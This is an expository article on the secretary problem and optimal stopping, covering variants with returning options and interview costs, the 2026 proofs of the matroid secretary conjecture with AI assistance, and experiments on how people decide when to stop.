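In Vardi's problem, each option appears twice, and all 2n appearances come in random order. This is mathematically the same as Hsiau and Lin's problem of applicants in pairs, so the best rule is also to wait until about 47 per cent of the different options have appeared, then take the best so far when it returns.

A searcher who doesn't know n can skip the waiting period and take the first returning option that is the best seen so far. Vardi proved that this rule picks the best option with probability (2n + 1)/(3n), which is always more than two-thirds. In the ordinary problem, a searcher who doesn't know n has no useful guarantee.

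The two-thirds is the chance that the search is still going when the best option first appears. Until then, exactly one of the remaining appearances is the return of the current best, so in a long search the chance that the search has not ended after a share t of the appearances is about 1 − t. The probability density of the best option first appearing at share t is 2(1 − t), since either of its two appearances may come first. Multiplying the two and integrating over the whole search gives 2/3.

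Bayón, Fortuny and colleagues (2020), in *The multi-returning secretary problem*, credit the returning problem to Garrod in 2012 and extend it to more appearances. The searcher now waits for the last appearance of the best option so far. For long searches, the results are:

| Appearances of each option | Share of different options to see first | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.368 |
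| 2 | 47.1% | 0.768 |
| 3 | 49.3% | 0.935 |
| 4 | 49.8% | 0.983 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 0.996 |

The limits for three or more appearances depend on an assumption about convergence that Bayón and colleagues did not prove, but their exact results for 10,000 options agree closely with these limits. The cutoff approaches one half because, with many appearances, a searcher who lets the current best go will almost certainly get the overall best if that option has not yet appeared. Letting the current best go is then better only if more than half of the options are still to come.

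Agrawal and Saxena (2026), in *Some Variations of the Secretary Problem*, let each option return with probability p instead of with certainty. Their searcher rejects everything in the looking phase, then takes the best option so far if it returns, and takes a new best option at its first appearance with probability 1 − p. With 100 options, their formulas give the probability of choosing the best option as 0.484 for p = 0.1, 0.597 for p = 0.25, 0.687 for p = 0.5 and 0.770 for p = 1.

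The figures for p = 0 and p = 1 agree with the known results, but those for p = 0.1 and p = 0.25 are too high. Even a searcher who learned at each option's first appearance whether it would return, and could take any returning option at any time, would win only about 44 per cent of the time for p = 0.1 and 55 per cent for p = 0.25. The error probably arises because the formulas give an option that hasn't come back yet the same probability p of returning at every stage, although it becomes less likely to return the longer it stays away. The rule also isn't the best possible, since it leaves the choice over a new record to a coin toss.

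### Paying for each interview

When the searcher knows the distribution of values, the cost of looking sets the reservation value. With ranks only, it changes the cutoff instead.

Let c be the cost of interviewing every option, as a share of what the best one is worth, and suppose that no other option is worth anything. If the searcher rejects a share x, the expected profit is the success probability, x × ln(1/x), minus c times the average share of options seen, x + x × ln(1/x). This is largest when

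**x = e^(−1/(1 − c))**

| Cost of seeing every option | Share to reject first | Success probability | Average share seen | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.368 | 73.6% | 0.368 |
| 0.10 | 32.9% | 0.366 | 69.5% | 0.296 |
| 0.25 | 26.4% | 0.351 | 61.5% | 0.198 |
| 0.50 | 13.5% | 0.271 | 40.6% | 0.068 |
| 0.75 | 1.8% | 0.073 | 9.2% | 0.005 |

A small cost shortens the looking phase but barely lowers the chance of success, because the success curve is flat near its peak. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, each interview costs £100 and hiring the best applicant is worth £20,000, so c is one half. With the usual 37 per cent cutoff, the employer expects to gain about £7,400 from hiring the best applicant and spend about £7,400 on interviews, so the search breaks even. Rejecting the first 13 or 14 applicants instead leaves an expected profit of about £1,350.

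If c is below 1, the employer should never give up partway through the search, because each new applicant's 1/n chance of being the best of all is worth more than the c/n cost of the interview. If c is above 1, the search isn't worth starting.

Demers reported a looking phase of 20.3 per cent for a cost of 1/n per option, assuming that the searcher pays only if the search succeeds. The reward for finding the best option then falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If the searcher had to pay either way, the same cost would make c equal to 1, and the search could at best break even.

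## What happens when several options may be taken?

An employer may have several posts to fill, and a seller may have several goods to sell. If only the single best option counts, each extra pick gives the searcher another chance at it. Gilbert and Mosteller worked out this case in 1966. A searcher with two picks should take the first record after 22.3 per cent of a long list, then the next record that comes after the 36.8 per cent mark. One of the two is the best option 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 36.8 per cent for a single pick.

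Most later work on several picks counts the total value of everything taken instead.

### Selling several identical goods

Suppose a seller has k identical concert tickets, and bidders arrive in random order. Each names a price and wants an answer at once. In *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True*, Singla (2026) traces this version of the secretary problem to work on auctions by Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes in 2004 and by Robert Kleinberg in 2005.

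A seller with one ticket can use the look-then-leap rule, with the highest bid from the looking phase as both the baseline and the price. The rule suits an auction because a later bidder's own bid determines whether they get the ticket but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by misstating what it is worth to them.

A seller with k tickets can learn a price in the same way. Once half the bidders have bid, about half of the k highest bids have probably appeared, so the (k/2)-th highest bid so far is a good estimate of the k-th highest overall. The seller can use it as the price for the second half. But a seller who sold nothing in the first half would lose about half the possible value.

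Kleinberg's rule avoids most of this loss by applying the same idea to the first half of the bidders, then to the first half of that half, and so on. With eight tickets, the seller uses the ordinary look-then-leap rule to sell at most one to the first eighth of the bidders. The price is then the highest bid from that eighth until a quarter of the bidders have come, and the total sold may reach two. From there until half have come, the price is the second-highest bid from the first quarter, and the total may reach four. For the remaining half, the price is the fourth-highest bid from the first half, and the total may reach eight.

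Kleinberg proved that the expected fraction of the full value the seller loses shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k as the number of tickets, k, grows, so a seller with many tickets gets nearly the full value. The square root comes from chance variation in the order of arrival. Of the 100 highest bidders, 50 come in the first half on average, with a typical error of 5, or 10 per cent. Of the 10,000 highest, 5,000 do, with a typical error of 50, or 1 per cent. The price learned from early bidders is therefore more accurate when there are more tickets to sell.

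### Constraints on the set

Often the limit is on which options can be taken together, not just how many. Suppose a hotel needs a cook, a waiter and a driver, and each applicant can do one or more of these jobs. The hotel can hire a group of applicants if it can give each of them a different job. If it has hired Ana as the waiter and Ben can only wait at table, it can still hire Ben if Ana can cook and that job is open, because she can become the cook instead.

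The groups the hotel can hire have two properties:

1. Any part of an allowed group is also allowed.
2. If one allowed group is smaller than another, the hotel can add someone from the larger group to the smaller one.

A collection of options with a rule that has these properties is a matroid, and mathematicians call the allowed sets independent. Its rank is the size of the largest allowed set, which is three for the hotel if it can fill every job. Selling k tickets corresponds to a matroid of rank k, and the ordinary secretary problem to one of rank one.

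For another example, suppose a company can lay cables between pairs of towns and never wants a loop, because the last cable in a loop would join towns that are already connected. The sets of cables without loops form a matroid.

Under a limited salary budget, an employer cannot always add someone from a larger affordable group to a smaller one. With £60,000 to spend, an employer can hire one person who costs £60,000 or two who cost £30,000 each, but cannot add either of the cheaper two to the expensive one.

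The difference determines whether a simple method works. Someone who sees all the options at once can go through them from the most valuable down and take each one that still fits. Jack Edmonds proved in 1971 that, among rules with the first property, this greedy method finds the most valuable allowed set for every assignment of values exactly when the rule is a matroid. It can fail with the salary budget. If the expensive applicant is worth 10 and the two cheaper ones are worth 7 each, the greedy method takes the expensive applicant, for a total of 10 instead of 14.

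Matroids have another useful feature. When a new option joins the list, it pushes at most one option out of the best allowed set.

### The matroid secretary conjecture

The matroid secretary problem keeps the random order and the immediate, final decisions, but the searcher sees each option's value, and the options taken must always form a set the matroid allows. Babaioff, Immorlica and Kleinberg posed the problem in 2007. They conjectured that the searcher can always expect at least a fixed share of the best allowed set's value, with the same share for every matroid.

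They could guarantee a share inversely proportional to log r, where r is the rank. Chakraborty and Lachish improved log r to its square root in 2012, and Lachish reached log log r in 2014. Log log r grows by only a fixed amount each time the rank is squared, but it has no upper limit. Nobody improved on this for general matroids in the next twelve years, although many special kinds had fixed guarantees. For cable networks, the best guarantee rose from 1/16 in 2007 to 1/3.95 in 2025.

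Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond* why the look-then-leap rule does not carry over to matroids. When there is only one place to fill, it stays free until the first record after the cutoff. In a matroid, a few early choices can block a very valuable option even when there is plenty of room for others.

In an example from Singla, the searcher sees three cables in the looking phase, worth 1 each, that join a central town to towns A, B and C. Later come the cables A–B, B–C and C–A, worth 2 each. A natural rule is to take a later cable if it belongs to the best loop-free set that can be made from the looking-phase cables and that cable alone. Each of the three later cables passes this test, but together they form a loop.

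### Singla's rule on a hat

Singla proved the conjecture in September 2026 with a rule that takes each member of the best set with probability at least 1/4. The rule is therefore 4-competitive, meaning that it gets at least a quarter of the best set's value on average.

He illustrates the difficulty on a small graph called a hat. It has four towns, U, V, A and B, and five possible cables:

| Cable | Joins | When it comes |
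|---|---|---|
| Worth 4 | U and A | looking phase |
| Worth 2 | A and V | looking phase |
| Worth 1 | U and B | then |
| Worth 3 | B and V | then |
| Worth 100 | U and V | last |

A cautious searcher might keep a plan that starts with the best set from the looking phase and always includes the cables already taken. They take each new cable that improves the plan. The 1 closes no loop, so they take it. The 3 closes a loop with the 4, the 2 and the 1, but the plan can drop the 2, so they take the 3 as well. U and V are now connected through B, so the searcher must refuse the 100. In 2021, Singla and three colleagues proved that rules of this kind cannot guarantee any fixed share. Their proof uses hats with many such paths between U and V.

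Singla's rule keeps a reference set, which starts with the options from the looking phase, and tests each new option using the best allowed set within it. A new option may join the reference set only if adding it doesn't change which of the options already dealt with belong to the best set. On the hat, the rule accepts the 1. Adding the 3 would make the best set 4, 3 and 2, which removes the 1, so the rule rejects the 3 and leaves the reference set unchanged. When the 100 comes, the best set becomes 100, 4 and 1. Only the 2 drops out, and the rule has not dealt with it yet, so the searcher gets the 100.

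Because an accepted option never leaves the best set, the options taken always form an allowed set. But the rule can still leave most places empty. Suppose there are r places and 4r applicants of almost equal value, and the rule changes the reference set only when it accepts someone. Eventually, the weakest person in the best set is one it has already accepted. Any later applicant who would improve the set would push that person out, so the rule refuses them all. It fills only on the order of √r places, or about 100 out of 10,000.

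To prevent this, Singla's rule also goes back over the options from the looking phase and considers removing them from the reference set. It is too late to take them, but removing them can make room for others. The full rule is:

1. Toss a coin for each of the n options and count the heads. Reject that many options at the start and put them in the reference set.
2. Go through all n options in n steps, one for each toss. Heads means that the next step deals with an option from the looking phase, in order of arrival, and tails that it deals with the next new arrival.
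3. For an option from the looking phase, consider removing it from the reference set. For a new arrival, consider adding it.
4. Make the change only if every option already dealt with keeps its status, inside or outside the best set.
5. Accept a new arrival if the rule has made the change and the arrival belongs to the new best set.

The proof depends on the changes being reversible. At each step, the rule compares two reference sets that differ only in the present option, and the test gives the same result whichever set it starts from. In the hat example, suppose the rule has dealt only with the 1, and the reference set contains the 4, the 2 and the 1. If the next step deals with the 4, the rule may remove it, because the 1 stays in the best set either way. If the reference set had contained only the 2 and the 1, the rule could have added the 4 for the same reason. If the next step deals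 with the 3, the test fails in both directions, because adding or removing the 3 changes whether the 1 belongs to the best set.

Each step therefore either swaps two reference sets or leaves both unchanged, so two different starting sets can never lead to the same later one. With five cables there are 32 possible starting sets, and the coin tosses make them equally likely. They remain equally likely after any number of steps, whatever the order of the steps, so knowing the reference set gives no information about that order.

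Any member of the best set overall, such as the 100, falls outside the looking phase half the time. When it arrives, it belongs to the best set within the reference set, because it faces fewer rivals there than in the whole list. It pushes out at most one other option, and the rule accepts it unless the rule has already dealt with that option. Since the order is independent of the reference set, the 100 comes before that option at least half the time, so its overall chance of being accepted is at least 1/4.

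The searcher needs to know the number of options in advance. They don't need to know the matroid in advance, as long as they can check whether options that have already arrived could be taken together.

### The same chance for every member of the best set

Since no rule can guarantee more than 1/e for a single choice in a long search, no rule can guarantee more for every matroid. The strong version of the conjecture says that 1/e can be guaranteed for every matroid. Abdi and colleagues had gathered evidence for it by computing the best possible guarantee for every matroid with seven options and nearly every one with eight, and all of these guarantees were above 1/e.

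*A 3.1462-Competitive Algorithm for Matroid Secretary* (Lin and Wang, 2026) soon raised the guarantee from 25 per cent to 31.8 per cent. Singla's rule fixes the status of every option it has considered, including those it rejected. Lin and Wang's rule protects only the options it has accepted and deletes others from the reference set at random times, which leaves more room for later arrivals.

Two groups reached 1/e for linear matroids within days of each other. In a linear matroid, each option corresponds to a vector, and a set of options is allowed if no vector in it is a combination of the others. Cable networks and the hotel's jobs are linear matroids, as are most other matroids that people study. One group was Abdi and colleagues, and the other was Bérczi, Dughmi and colleagues (2026), who published *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids*.

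Both aimed to reproduce the single-choice rule for every member of the best set at once. Suppose there are ten options, the cutoff is three, and the sixth option is a record. In the single-choice problem, the searcher has taken nothing yet with probability 3/5, and in that case takes the record. In a linear matroid, if the sixth option belongs to the best set so far, the rule should also accept it with probability exactly 3/5. This is possible only if the options already taken block it at most 2/5 of the time.

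Taking one vector can, together with those already taken, block many others, so controlling this risk for each option separately isn't enough. The proofs limit the average overlap between the accepted vectors and every line, plane and higher-dimensional space. After i options, with a cutoff of k, the overlap may average at most a share 1 − k/i of the space's dimensions. Both groups proved that some choice of acceptance probabilities always meets all these limits. Abdi and colleagues' version gives every member of the best set the same chance of being taken as the best option has in the ordinary problem, which is 39.9 per cent with ten options.

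The number of limits can be enormous, and neither paper shows how to compute the probabilities quickly. The proofs also rely on a rule for how the dimensions of spaces add up, and that rule fails in general matroids. The share of matroids that are linear shrinks to zero as the number of options grows.

### Huang's survival process

Huang (2026), in *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem*, proved the strong conjecture for every matroid. He started from a procedure that requires knowledge of the future, which no searcher has, and then found a rule that gives the same results without that knowledge.

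Give each option a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The survival process goes as follows:

1. Find the best allowed set among the options that arrive by time 1/e, or about 0.368.
2. Let the other options arrive. For each member of the early set, note the time σ at which later arrivals push it out of the best set so far. If this never happens, σ is 1.
3. Let each member of the early set survive with probability 1 + ln σ, independently of the others.

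An option pushed out at time 0.5 survives with probability 0.31, and one pushed out at 0.8 survives with probability 0.78. One that lasts until the end is certain to survive.

A member of the final best set arrives by time 1/e with probability 1/e. It then belongs to the early best set and survives, because no later arrival pushes it out. Its chance of surviving is therefore exactly 1/e. The survivors form an allowed set because they all belong to a single allowed set.

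A searcher cannot use this process because it picks among early options after seeing which later ones beat them. Huang's rule rejects everything until time 1/e. After that, it accepts only options in the best set so far, with a probability that depends on what it has already accepted. Huang chose these probabilities so that, at every moment, the accepted options have the same distribution as the survivors of a process that ends at that moment.

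This works because the two sets grow at the same rate. As the end of the survival process moves later, an early option that is still in the best set becomes more likely to survive. The searcher gives that extra probability to new arrivals instead. An option that joins the best set at time t must be accepted with average probability 1/(e × t), which is 74 per cent halfway through and 37 per cent at the end. In the single-choice problem, this is the chance that the place is still free. The average over all arrival times, with zero chance before 1/e, is again exactly 1/e.

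The hard part was showing that no acceptance probability has to exceed 1. The required probability at time t is 1/(e × t) multiplied by a ratio. The ratio compares the chance that the present accepted set would survive if the new option had been there from the start with the chance that it survives without that option. Huang proved by induction that this ratio is at most e × t, removing the most valuable option and comparing what remains.

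Calculating the ratio directly could take a very long time. Huang's final version avoids this by storing a hidden random number for each option and adjusting the numbers as options arrive. Its average running time grows only as a power of the number of options. Like Singla's rule, it requires only the number of options and which of those already seen can be taken together.

*As Easy as Rank One* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, November 2026), which combines the work of Singla, Huang and Abdi's group, proves that the rule takes each member of the best set with probability 1/e, independently of the others. If the best set has ten members, the searcher gets 3.7 of them on average and misses all ten only 1 per cent of the time. In the single-choice problem, the average share is the same, but the searcher misses the best option 63 per cent of the time.

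Joyce (2026), in *Multilevel Dynamic Thinning for Matroid Secretary*, used a different method to reach nearly the same guarantee. The method replaces the single reference set in Lin and Wang's rule with several nested ones, which brings the guarantee as close to 1/e as desired.

### The part AI played

After twelve years without progress on general matroids, several results came within about three weeks. Singla's paper appeared on 13 September, Abdi and colleagues dated theirs 16 September, and Huang had a first version of the 1/e rule by 19 September. All of these researchers used AI, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and their papers describe what it contributed.

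Singla found his algorithm during a long exploration with several OpenAI models, and the key idea emerged after he switched to Astra. Lin and Wang credit Astra with generating the main constructions and proof arguments in their paper. Huang developed his algorithm and analysis in extensive exchanges with Astra. He chose to simulate a distribution that no searcher could produce directly, and he kept working toward a complete solution after the model had produced partial results.

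Abdi and colleagues were working on the strong conjecture by April, when they were computing guarantees for small matroids. They say their exchanges with GPT-5.6 Sol and especially Astra were essential to the linear-matroid result. Astra also translated the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

Bérczi and colleagues were already trying to bound the overlap with every space. They had written the search for acceptance probabilities as a set of linear constraints, but could not show that the constraints always have a solution. Astra supplied the missing argument, which replaces partly overlapping spaces with nested ones, for which a solution is easier to find. Abdi and colleagues use the same bound and argument. The two groups worked independently but asked the same model about the same problem, which may help explain why their proofs are so alike.

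### What the guarantee covers

All these results compare the searcher with someone who sees every option before choosing. A searcher with a single place to fill can lose up to 63 per cent of the value by not knowing the future. The 1/e guarantee means that a matroid constraint never makes this loss worse. The hotel that must match applicants to jobs and the company that must avoid loops can expect at least as large a share of the value of their best possible set as an employer with one post can expect of the best applicant's value.

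Some matroids allow a much larger share, as Kleinberg's result for identical tickets shows. Abdi and colleagues list an earlier result that guarantees about one half for almost all matroids with many options. But letting the searcher take more options doesn't always raise the share, because the value of the best set can grow faster than the searcher's total. In a network whose shortest loop has at least four cables, a searcher who may take only three cables can expect more than 53 per cent of the best three. Abdi and colleagues point out that in some of these networks, a searcher who may take any number of cables that don't form a loop can get little more than 1/e of the best set.

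The guarantee also extends to searches where each value comes from its own unknown distribution and an opponent may choose the order of arrival. Abdi and colleagues proved that in every matroid, as with a single choice, one past value from each distribution is enough to guarantee half of what a prophet gets, provided the opponent fixes the order without seeing the past or new values.

All of this assumes that a set is worth the sum of its members' values. But two cooks with the same speciality may be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Joyce's *A Refined Analysis for Matroid Secretary with Submodular Objectives* (2026) covers such cases, where an option adds no more value to a set than it would to part of that set. It proves a guarantee of about 11.5 per cent of the best possible value for any matroid, provided that adding an option never lowers the set's value. Higher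 guarantees may be possible for networks and other special kinds of matroid.

Some constraints are not matroids. Suppose an agency assigns workers to shifts, and each offer pairs one worker with one shift. No worker can take two shifts, and no shift can have two workers. Each limit is a matroid on its own, but the two together are not. Singla adapted his rule to constraints that combine several matroids by accepting an option only if it passes the test for every matroid. With k matroids, the adapted rule guarantees at least 1/(8k²(k + 1)) of the best value, or about 1 per cent for two. If the only condition is that any part of an allowed set is also allowed, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best value. The best known guarantee shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of options.

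## How do people stop, and do they follow the rule?

The rules so far are advice, but researchers have also studied what people do, usually in simple computer games. People who see only relative ranks behave as if they used a look-then-leap rule, but they tend to stop too early. People who see actual values search differently, and the 37 per cent cutoff is a poor standard for judging them.

### Stopping too early

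Seale and Rapoport (*Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, 1997) ran the experiment on the basic problem that later researchers cite most often. Their subjects searched repeatedly and saw only each applicant's rank among those so far, updated with every new arrival. Bearden reports that they tended to stop sooner than the best rule would have. They also did not appear to improve with practice. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (*A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, 2020) similarly report that in experiments with ranks, people seem to have a cutoff but usually set it before they have seen 37 per cent of the applicants.

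Skipping 25 per cent of a long list instead of 37 per cent lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points. This may be why practice doesn't help, because a subject would have to play about four thousand searches with each cutoff before a difference that small stood out from chance.

One of several explanations researchers have offered for the early stopping is that searching is tedious, even when the experimenter charges nothing for it. The more tedious each look is, the shorter the best looking phase. By the formula for paid interviews, a cutoff of 25 per cent is best for someone who would find seeing the whole list as bad as losing 28 per cent of the best option's value. That is a strong dislike of searching, but not an absurd one when the prize is a few cents.

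An experiment with explicit search costs makes it less likely that hidden costs fully explain early stopping. Subjects could try to return to earlier options, and some paid for each look. Those who searched for free stopped too early, while those who paid searched too long. If everyone also had a hidden cost, those who paid should have stopped too early as well.

People may also overrate the option in front of them. With 100 options, a record in 20th place is the best of all with probability 0.20, and going on wins with probability 0.371. To prefer stopping, a searcher has to think the record's chances are nearly twice what they are, or underrate the 80 options still to come. When researchers asked subjects in a related task to estimate such chances, the subjects overestimated the quality of early applicants and gave too little weight to those they had not seen. Szajowski (2022), in *Sequential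 selections with minimization of failure*, attributes this explanation to Seale and Rapoport, although other accounts of their paper stress the burden of spending more time searching.

The third explanation is random error, which requires no bias. A searcher with the right cutoff may still make mistakes. One who stops by mistake ends the search, while one who passes over a record by mistake can still stop later, so errors in both directions make searches shorter on average. If a searcher with 100 options and the correct cutoff of 37 makes the wrong decision on one record in ten, about 35 per cent of searches end by accident during the looking phase. The searcher sees 52 options on average instead of 74, and wins 25.5 per cent of the time instead of 37.1. Anyone who looked only at where the searches stopped would conclude that the cutoff was too early. The researchers who proposed this explanation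 found that random error accounts for part of the early stopping in earlier data, but not necessarily all of it.

Szajowski's own explanation is that people mind some failures more than others. Suppose finding the best option is worth 1, a wrong choice costs β and ending with no choice costs γ. In a long search, the best share to reject is then

**e^(−(1 + γ)/(1 + β))**

If the two failures are equally painful, the best share of candidates to skip is still 36.8 per cent. If only ending with no one hurts, and it hurts half as much as success pleases, the share falls to 22.3 per cent. So early stopping can be a sensible response to the fear of ending with nothing. But the experimenter cannot observe β and γ, and some pair of values will fit almost any cutoff.

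Bearden suspected that people stop early because of the all-or-nothing payoff. Two later experiments came close to testing this by paying subjects more for better applicants. The subjects still stopped earlier than they would have under the best rule for that payoff, so the all-or-nothing payoff cannot fully explain early stopping. The rule that best described their choices had the right form, with standards that loosen in steps, but the steps came in the wrong places.

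### Learning from repeated searches

A manager who is hiring for the fiftieth time knows roughly what applicants are like. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) tested whether people learn from this kind of experience, with an online game that 6,537 people played a total of 48,336 times. In the game's story, an evil dictator shows the player 7 or 15 boxes of money. The player opens them one at a time and must stop at the box with the most money or die. The story was meant to make the solution harder to look up.

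The game shows dollar amounts instead of ranks. The website randomly assigned each player one of three distributions and drew the amounts from it in every game. Players knew nothing about their distribution when they started. Someone who knew it could win at most 62.2 per cent of games with 7 boxes and 59.9 per cent with 15. Following the look-then-leap rule wins 41.4 and 38.9 per cent.

First-time players did clearly worse than the look-then-leap rule. They caught up with it by about the second game, then gained another 10 to 15 percentage points. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reported a total gain of about 25 points over the first ten games, which left players about five points short of the maximum.

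For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues simulated a player with perfect memory who knows the best thresholds as percentiles and estimates each amount's percentile from all the amounts seen so far. This ideal learner does as well as the look-then-leap rule in its first game and reaches maximum performance within seven games. Human players learned a little more slowly.

The improvement came from better decisions at individual boxes. In their first game, players stopped about 25 per cent of the time at records that were too low to accept, and no more than 75 per cent of the time at records that were plainly high enough. A model with a fixed chance of stopping at each box, whatever it held, described these choices best. From the second or third game on, a model with a separate threshold for each box did best. The fitted thresholds fell from box to box, as the optimal ones do, and after four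 games with seven boxes the two sets were statistically indistinguishable. One or two fitted thresholds moved away from the optimal values again between the fifth and eighth games. Very few of the players can have calculated these thresholds.

Players managed this even though winning or losing was sometimes a misleading guide to how well they had played. A player who passes over a box worth taking may find a better one and win. In the next game, players who had won this way were slower to stop than those who had made the same mistake and lost. The difference had disappeared by the fifth game.

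Players were fastest to correct the mistake of stopping too late. Their searches shortened by a quarter to a third of a box over the first eight games. This does not contradict the experiments with ranks, because a player who is learning what a large amount looks like has good reason to accept one sooner.

Earlier experimenters had people play many games in which they saw the values, and found no learning. Goldstein and colleagues point out that most of those subjects knew the distribution from the start. In several studies the experimenters told subjects that the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 100, which left little to learn. The studies were also small. One had 12 to 14 people in each condition. It compared the first 40 games with the next 40, but most of the learning on the website took place in the first ten.

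Players could leave at any time, so better players may have been more likely to reach the later games. The curves looked much the same for those who played at least seven games, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. But the players were unpaid volunteers, many of whom came from a popular blog or a behavioural economics newsletter, and they may have enjoyed puzzles more than most people.

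One result suggests that players cared about more than finding the best box. In one of the three conditions, nearly all the amounts were close to $100 million, and the top two of 15 boxes differed by only about $80,000 on average. In theory this game is no harder than the others, because only percentiles matter. Yet players did worst at it because they stopped too early more often. Presumably a box holding $99.9 million looked good enough to them, even though only finding the best box counted.

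### A standard that loosens in a straight line

In most real searches, an option close to the best is worth nearly as much as the best. Baumann and colleagues asked 129 people to buy airline tickets. For each purchase, participants saw ten prices one at a time. They could not go back to a ticket they had refused, and they had to take the tenth if they refused the first nine. The cheapest of the ten tickets earned 20 points, the most expensive earned none, and the rest earned points in proportion. Prices averaged $180, with a standard deviation of $20. Participants first saw a large sample of prices to learn the distribution, then made 200 purchases.

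This is Moser's search, except that lower numbers are better. To pay as little as possible on average, a buyer should accept the first ticket only if it costs less than about $156. That limit should rise slowly at first, to $162 for the fifth ticket, and then faster, to $172 for the eighth and $180 for the ninth.

Participants loosened their standards by about the same amount at each step. Baumann and colleagues compared a model with a separate threshold for each ticket to one whose thresholds lie on a straight line. The straight-line model described people's choices almost as well, with three parameters instead of ten. A model that started from the best thresholds and allowed for a systematic bias did clearly worse. The look-then-leap model failed for every participant, and fitting it at all required treating the choices as nearly random.

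A straight line through a curve of this shape is too lenient at the start and too strict at the end. Participants bought early tickets that they should have refused. When only one ticket remained after the current one, they accepted the current one 28 per cent of the time, while the best rule accepts it half the time. They stopped at ticket 4.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the best rule, and earned only 6 per cent less than the best rule would have.

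In a second experiment, Baumann and colleagues gave each of three groups a different market. As the straight-line model had predicted, people searched too long where bargains were rare and stopped too soon where they were plentiful. The best rule calls for more searching where bargains are plentiful, but people did the opposite. A third experiment used prices of 60 real products from Amazon, and buyers knew only the average price of each. The pattern was the same, with an average stop at 4.6.

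People did not get better over time in either the first or the third experiment. Together with the evil dictator game, this suggests that people mainly learn the distribution of options from repeated searches. Participants who already knew the distribution did not discover the curve, perhaps because missing it made so little difference to their results.

### Is 37 per cent a fair benchmark?

In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, published in October 2026, Batisse Manhardt and Ja-Nae Duane asked 181 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 25 to find the highest of ten dollar amounts, one box at a time. Of the volunteers, 41.4 per cent stopped in the first three boxes and 50.3 per cent at box 6, 9 or 10. Only 3.3 per cent stopped in the range that Manhardt and Duane call optimal. They derive that range from the classic secretary problem, although the volunteers could see the dollar amounts.

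Stopping early is not proof of a bad search, so we can learn little from these figures about how well the volunteers searched. The look-then-leap rule rejects the first three of ten boxes, so by that standard every early stop was a mistake. But stopping there is often right for someone who knows the distribution of amounts. Such a searcher stops in the first three boxes about 26 per cent of the time with the best thresholds for finding the single highest amount, and 42 per cent of the time with Moser's thresholds, which aim for the highest average amount. The second figure nearly equals the observed 41.4 per cent, but this is a coincidence, since the volunteers knew nothing about the distribution.

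A narrow range of stopping places is also a poor test of whether people follow the rule. Someone who followed it perfectly, rejecting three boxes and taking the next record, would stop at box 4 or 5 only 40 per cent of the time and would reach box 10 in a third of searches. The study used only three fixed sets of ten amounts, so the peaks at boxes 6, 9 and 10 may just reflect where the large amounts were.

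Manhardt and Duane's own measure of success supports the same conclusion. People who stopped later did not end with more money. The estimated loss was 11 cents for each additional box, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the accepted amounts lay between $160 and $201.

A fair benchmark depends on what the searcher knows. Someone who sees a single list of amounts from an unknown source cannot be sure of doing better than the look-then-leap rule, so 41.4 per cent is a reasonable target for the first game with seven boxes. After a few games from the same source, the target should be close to 62.2 per cent. A player who then wins half the time is doing better than the look-then-leap rule but can still improve.

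The study mainly tested nudges, small features of a screen that steer people's choices. It combined a counter of boxes opened, information about what other people did, and a visual cue that drew attention to one choice. People with a counter opened about 1.2 more boxes, perhaps because they saw it as progress towards a goal. Manhardt and Duane had expected the counter to make people stop sooner, by reminding them of what they had let go. People who saw only the counter accepted $192.21 on average, while those who also saw what others did accepted $181.83, the lowest of any group. The eight groups had about 23 people each, so the effects of particular combinations need to be tested in a larger study.

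### Take a dozen

Even someone who sees only ranks may do well to stop early. Dudey and Todd (2001), in *Making good decisions with minimal information*, consider a searcher who notes only whether each option is the best so far. They argue that how well this searcher can do depends on what counts as good. Todd and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had explored the question in 1999 by simulating people in search of a mate. Besides the chance of finding the best partner, they looked at more forgiving aims, such as finding a partner of high quality on average. They suggested that people "take a dozen" by looking at twelve potential partners and then choosing the next one who is better than all of them.

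The formulas for the look-then-leap rule show what this gains. In the table, a searcher who finds nothing better has to take the last option.

| Number of options | Options rejected first | Chance of the best | Chance of one in the top tenth | Average final rank | Average number seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.259 | 0.81 | 9.9 | 38 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.371 | 0.66 | 20.0 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.054 | 0.89 | 45 | 66 |
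| 1,000 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 186 | 736 |

For anyone who would be happy with an option in the top tenth, a cutoff of twelve options is much better than a cutoff of 37 per cent, and it takes far less searching. With a thousand options, only 1.2 per cent of searchers using the cutoff of twelve reject the best option and end up with the last, compared with 37 per cent of those using the longer cutoff.

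A fixed dozen also removes the need to know the length of the list, which few people looking for a partner can know. Its average rank is only modestly worse than that of the best single cutoff, even with a thousand options (45 compared with 31). But the chance of finding the very best option falls close to zero in a long list.

### Feynman's restaurant problem

In all these searches people choose once and can't go back to an option they rejected. In many everyday situations they can choose again and return to earlier options. A regular at a restaurant, for example, can try a new dish tonight and go back to an old favourite tomorrow. The physicist Richard Feynman worked on the question of when to stop trying new dishes.

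Suppose the quality of dishes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are always more dishes to try, and the diner wants the most enjoyment in total. The best dish so far has quality x, and m meals remain, including this one. A new dish averages 0.5, so trying one costs x − 0.5 tonight. In return, it raises the standard of every later meal by (1 − x)²/2 on average, because the diner will keep the new dish if it is better and forget it if it is not. Over the m − 1 later meals, the gain equals the cost when

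**x = √m/(1 + √m)**

With 100 meals left, the diner should keep trying new dishes until one is better than 91 per cent of those on offer. With ten meals left, 76 per cent is enough, and at the last meal the diner should order the favourite if it is better than average. As in Moser's search, the standard falls as time runs out. But a poor choice here spoils only one meal, while in the secretary problem it ends the search.

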